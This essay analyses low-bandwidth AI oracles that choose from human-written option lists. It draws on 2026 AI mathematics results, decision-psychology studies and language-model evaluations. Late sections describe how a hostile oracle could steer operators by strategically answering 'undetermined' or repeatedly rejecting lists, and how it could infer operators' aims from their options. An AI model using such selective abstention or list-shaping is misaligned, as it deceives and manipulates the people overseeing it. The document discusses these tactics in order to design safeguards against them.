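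Alice then gives up on policy. Her AI will only prove theorems that people have selected in advance, using Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof, outputs a 1 or a 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

The people outside still receive only one bit, as they would from a low-bandwidth oracle with two options. But a sound verifier will not output a 1 for an invalid proof, so they can trust a 1 even if the AI is hostile. They learn much less from a 0, because the theorem may be false or too difficult to prove, or the AI may be withholding a proof.

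Bob's remaining objection is that the system is useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. She thinks the system could advance mathematics by more than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead. But at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, he thinks it would have saved a week or a month. Researchers there hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them." (Alice's next idea, to let the AI suggest theorems too, belongs to a later section.)

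Bob sets a high standard, since he wants a system that could rescue the world from dangerous AI, and his estimate of a week or a month is only a guess about one small field. But anyone who writes a list for an oracle faces the same difficulty, because the AI can settle only the questions that people have managed to ask, and in some fields coming up with those questions is most of the work.

### The open problems of 2026

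In 2026 AI companies ran something close to Alice's experiment, except that they kept the proofs. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. For 42% of them, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of using OpenAI's best public service, and the paper estimates the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

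The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that the wave of results has no precedent in the history of science, but compares it to what professional Go players went through after the program AlphaGo. djbinder notes that Go players can still compete with each other, while a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it.

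These results show that a question can be worth far more than the person who wrote it can get out of it. Riemann wrote his down 167 years before anyone could answer it, but the gap can be much shorter. In the summer, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio named two open problems in an online interview. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that within days a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, which the student had obtained from an OpenAI model. OpenAI has since published solutions to probably eight of the ten problems he had most hoped to see solved in his career. He had written an excellent list of problems, most of which he could not solve himself.

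Writing such a list still takes expertise. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom collected them on a website. Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This care matters more with formal proof, because a computer will certify a proof of the wrong statement. Four days after OpenAI's release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard version in Lean's mathematical library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

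A low-bandwidth oracle would have delivered only part of this value. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out. If they put its probability at 99%, learning whether it was true would give them only 0.08 bits of information on average. The verdict alone would still have been useful, because many other results depend on the hypothesis being true. But the same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said months earlier that people prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alice's thermite would have destroyed that new mathematics or connection.

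In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made a similar point about the October papers. He wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications, but expected some to emerge if mathematicians came to understand the papers' clever ideas and used them elsewhere. An oracle that can output only "true" or "false" gives them no ideas to understand. Its answer is most useful when it is unexpected or gives people a reason to stop. Seventy-eight of the 372 results were counterexamples, and a mathematician who has spent years trying to prove a false conjecture would be glad of a reliable answer of "false", even without an explanation.

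Bob's objection still stands, because he had already granted that some fields of mathematics would leap ahead. Those fields had many precise questions, and proofs that a computer could check. The results of 2026 support that concession, but they don't show what such a system could do in a field where people are still looking for the questions. Even in mathematics, people did more than write down the problem. Alpöge directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach before Claude made technical advances that he could not fully follow. It is also unclear how the problems AI solved differ from the rest. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the 4,000 it was given, and the company has not published the list of failures, as noted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

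Some mathematicians worry that questions will become scarce. After OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter. They warned that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* explains that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI removes that struggle, people may have fewer questions to ask it later.

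Practical problems often lack a ready-made question. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience cites compressed sensing, the mathematics that allows an MRI machine to build an image from far fewer scans. This did not seem possible at first, and its inventors had to ask the right questions before there was anything to prove. The mathematician believes that current AI could have sped up the work but would not have known what to ask. AI has made many such opinions out of date this year. But even a very clever low-bandwidth oracle could not have asked the questions, because only its operators can ask them.

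The doctors' situation with the new disease is more like that of the inventors of compressed sensing than that of the mathematicians of 2026. Nobody has spent decades compiling a list of treatments worth trying, so how much the oracle can help them depends on how many good treatments they can think of now.

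## How good are people at listing the options?

When people list what they could do, what they want or what might go wrong, most leave out a lot, and most don't notice. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s by comparing people's lists with fuller ones. The omissions matter here because an AI that may only choose from a list can't choose a good option that is missing from it.

In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, Gettys (1983) complains that most work by decision theorists starts from a problem whose possible actions somebody has already listed. The best choice on such a list can still be a poor one. His group at the University of Oklahoma ran 18 experiments over three years to study how people come up with actions and foresee their results.

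### Listing things to do

In one of the group's problems, a Canadian student at the university doesn't have enough money to live on, and immigration rules bar the student from taking a regular job. Participants have to list everything the student could do about it. The group's early results appeared in a 1981 technical report with the same title as a later journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). The college students in those experiments listed 12 actions on average, though one listed only two and another listed 35. When the researchers pooled the answers, individuals rarely came close to the combined list.

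In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) tested whether experts do better. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep up its supply of talented, motivated students, a subject these students dealt with daily. Each student talked until they ran out of ideas, and the experimenter then urged them to continue until they ran out again. This typically took about 90 minutes in all. The students also had a week to write down any further ideas. Together they produced 180 different actions. The average student listed 26 of these, or 14%, and the best listed 63.

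Engelmann and Gettys still considered this an excellent performance. They had sorted the 180 actions under a few broad aims, such as attracting good applicants. Each aim had several courses of action, and they valued each course by its best action. By this measure, the best student came close to the pooled list. Ten of the 12 also thought of the highest-rated action, giving students more money.

The measure that should concern an operator depends on how much the options within a category differ. If two antibiotics work about equally well, doctors who list only one of them lose little. But if only one of 20 antiviral drugs works, thinking of "antivirals" doesn't help the doctors, because the oracle has to name a specific drug for them to give.

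The normal model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the loss from missing options. A perfect oracle would gain about 2.0 standard deviations from a list of 26 options and 2.7 from a list of 180. So if the missing actions are about as good as the others, one student's list provides nearly three-quarters of the possible gain, with a seventh of the vetting. The loss is much greater if one action is far better than all the rest. If people missed actions at random, that action would have only a 14% chance of being on the average student's list. Ten of the 12 found the top-rated action, which suggests that people don't miss actions at random, but that action was "more money", which is very obvious.

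### Listing what matters

Operators also have to list their objectives, because the score can reward only what somebody remembered to include. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people do this for decisions they care about. In their first study, 62 MBA students wrote down everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28. On average, they ticked 13.6 but had written down only 6.0 of those beforehand.

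The missing objectives were often important. In the second study, 70 executive MBA students did the same task and picked out their ten most important objectives. A week later, after they had had time to forget which ones they had thought of themselves, they ranked the ten. Thirty-five per cent had failed to list the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

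The third study gave people more time and a decision they were currently facing. Its 28 participants were MBA students interviewing for summer internships. They had a week to think about their objectives, were reminded halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later called relevant. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

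Ticking a box is easier than remembering, but participants don't seem to have ticked whatever sounded sensible. They gave a rating of only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective, mentoring other employees, which the researchers had included as a check. The master list also has separate items for similar ideas, such as "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", so a student who wrote down one could seem to have forgotten the other. But participants could match a single entry of their own to several items, and Bond and colleagues thought they did this too generously, if anything.

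These studies don't show that people with longer lists of objectives make better decisions. Someone who forgets an objective while writing a list may remember it on seeing an option that violates it. An oracle that chooses only to maximize its score won't make the same correction, so if the doctors forget to include lasting kidney damage in the score, the oracle won't take it into account.

### Failing to notice what is missing

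People who can't think of an option may still realise that their list is incomplete. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether they do, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. The tree had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

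Some participants saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The table's third column shows the total share that people who saw the whole tree gave to "all other problems" and the three removed branches.

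| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

Participants assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. For example, students blamed the battery, which was still on the diagram, for 43% of failures instead of 26%.

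Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. Compared with mechanics who saw the whole tree, those who saw the shortened tree moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, though, and even they overlooked more than half of what was missing.

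The participants may have been trusting rather than careless. They had read in the instructions that the diagram showed "major deficiencies", so they could reasonably assume that anything left out was minor. An operator who checks a colleague's list is likely to make the same assumption, and missing an option this way does as much harm as missing it through carelessness.

People also seem to underestimate how many options they have left off their own lists. In a second experiment, Engelmann and Gettys gave the problem of the penniless Canadian to 12 undergraduates and the 12 graduate students, then asked them how many reasonable actions they thought they had missed. The undergraduates had listed an average of 10.6 actions and typically thought they had missed five, which implies a complete list of about 16. But the graduate students had listed an average of nearly 18, and typically thought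 they had missed four more.

An operator who doesn't notice a gap in the list is worse off than one who notices it but can't fill it. Doctors who know they may have missed a treatment can keep looking, ask someone else or treat the oracle's answer with caution, but they will stop looking if they believe their list is complete. They won't learn of the gap from the oracle's reply, because it names a member of *L* whether the list is good or bad.

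Suppose a ninth treatment would raise the cure rate from 50% to 90%, and another day of searching would find it half the time if it exists. If there is a 47% chance that the list lacks such a treatment, the search is worth 9.4 percentage points on average. Doctors who made the same error as the first group of students did about the car would put the chance at 14% and value the search at only 2.8 points, so they could easily decide it wasn't worth a day.

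Vetting has the same weakness. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. An operator who can think of only three ways an option might do harm may therefore judge it safer than would an operator who can think of six for the same option. Gettys suggests that the problem may continue after the choice, though he had not yet tested the idea. In his example, a doctor who gives a patient penicillin without having thought of a rash as a possible result may not recognise the rash as a warning.

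### What helps

More time helps only a little. In their week of further thought, the graduate students at Oklahoma added an average of 2.3 actions each to the 30.3 they had already given (counting repeats), an increase of about 8%. The internship applicants also had a week and still missed more than half of their objectives. Engelmann and Gettys report that their group had earlier offered people substantial payments and found no improvement in the number or quality of their actions. The group had also found that people can produce more ideas after saying that they have none left, so operators can at least ask everyone to go on a little longer.

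Pooling several people's lists helps much more. In 1995 Keeney began helping the technology company Seagate define the aims of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking in turn about customers, shareholders, employees and so on, and then sent each executive their list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of the 39, and only one had named more than half.

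Bond and colleagues print a record of which executive named which objective. From this one can calculate what share of the 39 a smaller group would have found on average:

| Executives whose lists are pooled | Share of the 39 objectives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 90% |

The second person adds 22 percentage points, while going from four people to six adds only ten. An operator with a limited budget would therefore gain far more from adding a second and third author than from giving the first author another week.

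Separate lists also help with the harder problem of noticing gaps. Another person will probably add more items if many appear on only one list, but if nearly all appear on several, the lists probably cover most of what people like these can think of. A standard estimate of how many new items the next person will add is the number of items only one person has named, divided by the number of people so far. Only three of Seagate's 39 objectives were named by only one of the 12 executives, so a thirteenth would have added about 3/12, or a quarter of an objective.

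The Oklahoma graduate students were much further from a complete list. Their 12 lists had about 312 entries between them, covering 180 actions. At least 48 of those actions must have come from only one student, since naming the other 132 just twice each brings the total to 312. By the same estimate, a thirteenth student would have added at least four new actions.

The comparison flatters the executives somewhat. Keeney had grouped their more detailed aims under the 39 headings, and he encouraged them to discuss their first lists with other people, both of which make lists overlap more. The method works best when everyone writes alone before anyone talks. Once somebody has suggested a drug in a meeting, the others may write it down too, and the overlap no longer shows how many of them would have thought of it. (Keeney did not compare his interviews with a group meeting, so the case can't show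 which would have produced the longer list.)

Prompts help people working alone. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tried several ways of getting people to list more objectives. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories to think about, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. The warning is especially relevant to operators because people tend not to notice what they have left out. It is easy to give, and the earlier studies suggest it would nearly always be true.

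Operators can use their objectives to think of options, by taking the objectives one at a time and asking what would achieve each. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied this method in five experiments on important personal decisions. For example, doctors who think only of curing the patient will list drugs. If they also ask how to stop the disease from spreading, they may think of treating the patient's family. If they ask how to keep people out of hospital, they may think of a version of the drug that a nurse can give at home.

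However, the method depends on the list of objectives, and people working alone leave out about half of them. Operators who use objectives as prompts should therefore first pool objectives from several people. This is not extra work, because they need the same list for the score.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that experience and prompting with objectives both improved people's ability to create alternatives. Engelmann and Gettys, however, found that their graduate students did about as well on the Canadian's money troubles, where they had no special knowledge, as on their own department. The graduate students produced 213 actions for the money problem, compared with the undergraduates' 127. They also scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of common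 objects, and people with higher scores tended to do better on the money problem. Engelmann and Gettys concluded that the graduate students' advantage came mainly from a general talent for thinking of varied ideas.

Their experiments can't rule out a benefit from expertise, because the researchers didn't give novices the question about the department. They thought novices didn't know enough to try, which is a reason to think that knowledge matters. Someone who has never heard of a drug can't put it on a list, however inventive they are. It seems sensible for operators to choose people who know the subject and, among them, those who think of unusual things.

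### Measuring people against other people

Most participants in these experiments were students, and most groups were small. They dealt with ordinary problems such as paying the rent, choosing a business school or starting a car. Doctors facing a new disease have better training and stronger reasons to be thorough, but less experience of the problem. The Seagate executives were knowledgeable, motivated and well prompted, but on average they still left out nearly two-thirds of the combined list.

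The percentages also depend on what the researchers counted as a complete list, which was always one that people had written. The 12 executives found 100% of the objectives only because the researchers defined the total as whatever the 12 had found. An option that nobody thought of doesn't count as missing, so all these figures overstate how complete people's lists are. Philosophers of science have raised the same problem about theories that no scientist has yet conceived.

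How much this matters for an oracle depends on the problem. There may be a limited number of ways for a student without a work permit to pay the rent, so a far more intelligent mind might add little to the pooled list. But there are vastly more possible drugs than any group of doctors could consider, so it could add an enormous number of treatments to theirs. We can't tell which kind of problem we have from the overlap between people's lists. If 12 doctors with similar training all write down the same eight treatments, the estimate of how many new ones a thirteenth doctor would add is zero. That is probably right for a doctor with the same training, but we can't use it to estimate how many a much more capable mind would add.

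## What happens when the best answer is not on the list?

An oracle that chooses from a list will name the best option on it, even if every option is bad. Suppose one team of doctors lists four treatments for the new disease, and the best cures only 5% of patients. Another team's best treatment cures 65%. Both teams will eventually learn how all their treatments perform, and both score the oracle by Armstrong's rank rule, which gives 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst. The oracle therefore scores 1 for naming the best treatment on either list.

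| Rank | Cure rate, first list | Cure rate, second list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 65% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 64% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3% | 63% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2% | 62% | 0 |

The oracle names the top treatment on each list and earns full marks from both teams, because the scoring rule depends only on rank. Comparing its choice with another treatment drawn at random from the same list also gives both lists the same score, since the choice is two percentage points better on average in each case. The scores differ only if the teams award points for results, such as one for every patient cured. Even then, the first team learns how bad its list was only after treating people.

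The oracle's confidence can be just as misleading. Suppose the doctors list four possible causes of the disease. The oracle assigns an 8% probability to a virus, 1% to a bacterium, 0.5% each to a fungus and a parasite, and the other 90% to causes that nobody listed. If the four listed probabilities have to add up to 100%, it multiplies each by ten and reports an 80% chance of a virus.

### The best of a bad lot

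Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen raised it against inference to the best explanation, the practice of concluding that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. His argument has three premises:

1. People can compare only the explanations they have thought of.
2. The best of these is probably true only if the true explanation is probably among them.
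3. Comparing the explanations with each other does not show that the true one is among them.

Being the best explanation on a list is not enough to make an explanation believable, because it may be the best of a bad lot. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that this would be so even if the best possible explanation were always true, because people choose between the explanations they have, and the best possible one may not be among them. Believing the best explanation on the list therefore requires a further premise, that the list probably contains the truth.

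Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to doubt that premise in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He called it the problem of unconceived alternatives, and it has two premises:

1. Scientists in the past repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists adopted.
2. Today's scientists are no better at thinking of every serious alternative.

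If both are true, today's scientists are probably missing some good theories too. For example, physicists in 1800 had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity, but nobody had thought of general relativity, which fits the same evidence.

One reply to van Fraassen is that scientists' background knowledge rules out most conceivable explanations, so the truth may well be among the few that remain. But they may have accepted their background theories by the same kind of inference. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds the best-known replies unconvincing but thinks van Fraassen's argument fails anyway, because beating its rivals is not what justifies believing an explanation. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only when people already have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which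 is usually late in an inquiry. Doctors who followed this advice would survey the possible treatments thoroughly before asking the oracle anything.

Critics of Stanford question his second premise because there are far more scientists now than in 1800, with better instruments, so they may leave fewer gaps. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may discourage the most unusual ideas. Without settling this for all of science, operators can check how often their own earlier lists lacked the best option. The experiments in the previous section suggest that they will find this happened often.

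The argument is less damaging for a list of actions than for a list of theories, because an action can be good enough without being the best. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* mentions a common proposal that the best explanation should also meet a minimum standard of goodness. This doesn't fully solve the problem for theories, since a false theory can explain the evidence very well. But if doctors want a treatment that cures at least 40% of patients and the oracle's choice cures 60%, they have what they wanted, even if an unlisted drug would have cured 90%.

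The doctors still need to know whether the oracle's choice meets their standard, and they can't tell from the choice alone. One simple remedy is to put the current treatment on the list. If it cures 10% of patients and the best new idea cures 5%, the oracle will choose the current treatment, and the doctors will learn that none of their ideas is an improvement. This needs no special scoring rule, because the current treatment has a cure rate like any other option. For a new disease, though, the current treatment is a low standard. If 1% of patients recover without treatment, the oracle will recommend the drug that cures 5%, and the doctors won't know whether 5% is good enough.

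### Survey answers

People also tend to choose from whatever list they are given. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment in which they asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five answers, and others answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report these figures:

| Answer | Chosen from the card | Given in people's own words |
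|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Only 1% of the people shown the card gave an answer that wasn't on it, while nearly 60% of the answers people gave without the card fell outside its five categories. The proportions who mentioned high income or job security were almost the same in both versions. A researcher who saw only the answers from people shown the card would have had no reason to suspect that the card left out enjoyable work.

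Some of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the free answers, since a person who talks about liking a job may mean much the same as one who ticks "accomplishment". Kalton and Schuman also note some indirect evidence that answers from a well-made list are sometimes more accurate than free answers. But a good list was difficult to make. Schuman and Presser based a new list on people's own words, and it still covered only 58% of the free answers in later experiments.

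A missing option can also be better than those on the list. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office asked residents to choose between pairs of ideas for a greener city, starting with 25 that officials had collected. Residents could also add their own ideas, and they submitted 464 over about four months. Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents. Even a perfect chooser limited to the original 25 would therefore have missed most of the city's favourites. This doesn't mean that the average resident had better ideas than the officials, since residents' ideas greatly outnumbered theirs.

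People are less likely to give an opinion on an unfamiliar subject if "no opinion" is one of the options. When interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when the question included that option.

### Language models

In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave language models questions with only wrong options and found that larger models were better at refusing to choose. A 2025 study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 medical questions and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell by 9 and 16 percentage points for two of the six models, and by 26 to 38 points for the other four.

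Those results are old, but newer models still make the same mistake. The nearest commercial equivalent of a low-bandwidth oracle is a decision model, which reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of text. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 100 simple sums, each with three possible answers and "None". Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when it was on the list, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when the right answer was missing.

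Jev could recognize that the answers were wrong. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, the list offered 642, 639 and 644, and Jev chose 639. But when the researchers asked three yes-or-no questions, one about whether each number was correct, it rejected all three. Across the sums with no right answer on the list, it rejected every wrong number 99% of the time when asked this way. The problem also depended on the task and the model. Jev made no mistakes on 64 questions about refund policies, with or without the right answer on the list. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that reasons before it answers, made no mistakes on the sums.

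In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev and two other decision models, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When a list had no correct option and no "none of the above", the models' average confidence in their choice was between 49% and 87%, depending on the model and the task. When "none of the above" was added and the other options had nothing to do with the question, the models chose it at least 93% of the time. They did much worse on legal cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation. Given ten articles of the human rights convention and "none of the above", Jev correctly chose "none of the above" in 37% of cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid d1 in 7%. Doctors' lists will look more like the legal ones, since they will contain only plausible treatments.

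A model may be highly confident in an option that is no better than the others. Munot also gave the models lists of five identical copies of a correct answer. For one list, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the first copy a probability of 82% and none of the others more than 9%.

Telling a model that the list may have no valid option works better than threatening it with a penalty. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and let nine language models choose a remaining option or abstain. Even when instructed to abstain if no option was valid, the models chose a wrong answer between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time, often on questions they had consistently answered correctly when the right option was there. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong answer on 31% of such questions without the instruction and 9% with it. Changing the stated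 penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

The last result is weak evidence about how an oracle that actually maximizes its score would behave. Kim and Jung described the penalties in the instructions but did not train the models on them, so the penalties had no consequences for the models. Operators who rely on a score need to know whether their AI responds to it, which they can test by changing the penalty and seeing whether the answers change.

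A model may also abstain because it doesn't know the answer, rather than because the right answer is missing from the list. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, asked eight recent models 194 questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Every list included "I abstain from answering". Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only five percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time when the right answer was on the list and 74% when it wasn't. The questions were hard, and some of the "right" answers may have been wrong because no expert had checked them.

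Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the right answer is missing from a list. At these rates, an abstention from ChatGPT Astra should raise that chance only to 74/(74 + 63), or 54%. A rejection from Jev can be much more informative. Zhong and colleagues found that Jev usually gave "None" a higher probability when the right answer was missing, even when it chose a number instead. They therefore counted a list as rejected whenever that probability passed a threshold, which they had set using other sums. This raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while Jev still got 97% right when the answer was present. A rejection by this rule would raise the operator's 50% to at least 79/(79 + 3), or 96%.

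### Adding "none of these"

Adding a catch-all option such as "none of these" to a list of eight treatments only slightly raises the most information an answer can carry, from 3 bits to about 3.2. With that option, the doctors may find out that their list is bad before they treat anyone.

But if the AI picks "none of these", its users won't find out what is missing. The list might have the right drug at the wrong dose, or the patient might need surgery. In *Enum With Fallback*, the software company dottxt suggests that programmers who use language models to sort things into categories add the category "other" and require the model to describe in its own words what didn't fit. This is sensible for sorting customer complaints, but it lets an untrusted oracle write free text, which the list was meant to prevent.

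A catch-all option also needs its own scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in their formal definition of a question, but they use it only to test whether naming an option changes which one is best. Their stock-market rule gives no score for a blank answer because a blank has no rank.

The simplest solution is to give "none of these" a fixed score. Suppose the oracle's score for naming a treatment is the proportion of patients cured, and its score for "none of these" is always 0.2. It will choose "none of these" whenever it predicts that the best treatment on the list would cure fewer than 20% of patients. The fixed score sets the lowest cure rate the doctors will accept, so they have to choose it with care. If they set it at 0.7, the oracle will reject a list whose best treatment cures 65% of patients.

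A fixed score for "none of these" doesn't work with a rank rule, because it can lead the oracle to accept a list of bad treatments and reject a list of good ones. Suppose the doctors score treatments by rank and give "none of these" 0.6. On the list where cure rates run from 2% to 5%, an oracle that can rank the treatments names the one that cures 5%, which scores 1. On the list where they run from 62% to 65%, an oracle that can't tell the treatments apart would score only 0.5 on average by naming one, so it answers "none of these".

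Questions with a true answer have a similar problem. Under Kim and Jung's main rule, a right answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one and abstaining earned nothing. An oracle that assigns its best option a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 4*p* − (1 − *p*) for naming it, so it should abstain when *p* is below 20%. The probability could be that low because the right answer is missing, or because the list has ten options that all look equally likely.

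Operators can separate these cases by offering two catch-all options, "none of these" and "undetermined". They score "none of these" like any other answer, counting it as right if the true answer turns out to be unlisted, and they give "undetermined" a fixed score. This works for the cause of a disease, which the doctors may eventually discover. It is much harder for treatments, because the doctors would have to try all eight to show that none was good enough.

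Some oracles can refuse to answer, which gives them a catch-all option that nobody intended. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused nearly half of the lists that Munot had filled with randomly drawn options, and it gave no reason. A refusal, an error message or a long delay also conveys information, so operators should count each as an option and decide in advance how to score it.

### Influence through "undetermined"

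Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still influence people by choosing when to answer "undetermined". Suppose a funder asks about ten research projects, and seven of them would succeed. An oracle that favours one of the seven can answer "yes" for that project and "undetermined" for the other six. If it answered "no" for those six, some of them might get funding elsewhere, succeed and expose the lie. But nobody can easily prove that an oracle knew more than it admitted with an "undetermined" answer.

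"None of these" gives an oracle a similar power over what goes on the list. If the doctors respond by listing eight new treatments, the oracle can keep rejecting lists until one includes a particular treatment. Over five lists of eight, it can choose from 40 treatments, although each list offers only eight. Patients may also go untreated in the meantime.

An oracle that cares only about its score in the current episode has no reason to do this, so the danger comes from one that also cares about something else. The scoring rule can discourage the tactic by lowering the oracle's score. If rejection earns a fixed 0.2 points, an oracle that rejects a treatment with a 50% cure rate gives up 0.3 points, but it gives up only 0.01 if the best treatment has a 21% cure rate.

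Operators can also test an oracle with questions whose answers they already know and count how often it answers "undetermined". This will catch an oracle that abstains far too often, but not one that abstains occasionally on the questions that matter to it. An AI that abstains as often as ChatGPT Astra did on the Arctic questions could hide a few dishonest abstentions among many honest ones.

The catch-all therefore needs vetting like every other option, and it is harder to vet than a treatment. Doctors can look up what a drug does, but the effect of "none of these" depends on what they do after hearing it. They can decide that in advance, for example by agreeing to search for one more day and then choose a treatment themselves, without asking the oracle again.

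## What does a list of options tell the AI about the people who wrote it?

Suppose a city council asks an oracle how much to change next year's library budget, and the only answers it offers are cuts of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The council never mentions that it has already decided on a cut, but the oracle can easily guess this because no option keeps or raises the budget. The oracle can also guess that the council thinks it could defend a 20% cut but not a 30% one.

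Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much the missing option reveals. Suppose the oracle starts with a 50% estimate that the council has decided on a cut. If a council that has decided leaves out "no change" nine times in ten, and an undecided one leaves it out one time in ten, the list should raise that estimate to 90%.

Limiting the oracle's answers does not limit what it can learn from the list of options. Its choice among four options carries at most two bits. If the council could have offered any four whole percentages between a 50% cut and a 50% rise, it had about four million lists to choose from, so the one it wrote can carry up to 22 bits.

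### What a list can give away

A leak is anything the oracle can infer from the options about the operators' aims, beliefs or fears. The doctors with the new disease could leak several things at once:

| What leaks | What the oracle might notice in the doctors' list |
|---|---|
| The question itself | Every option is a drug with a dose, so somebody probably wants to know how to treat a patient |
| What the authors believe | Six of the eight drugs are antivirals, so the doctors probably suspect a virus |
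| What they have ruled out | No option involves surgery, or waiting to see whether the patient recovers |
| What they fear | Every option includes a weekly kidney test |
| Which answer they hope for | One option has a detailed schedule, while the others have only a name and a dose |

Some of these leaks are easy to prevent. The doctors can hide which treatment they favour by describing all eight in the same detail. But they can hardly hide that they suspect a virus unless they add treatments they expect to be useless.

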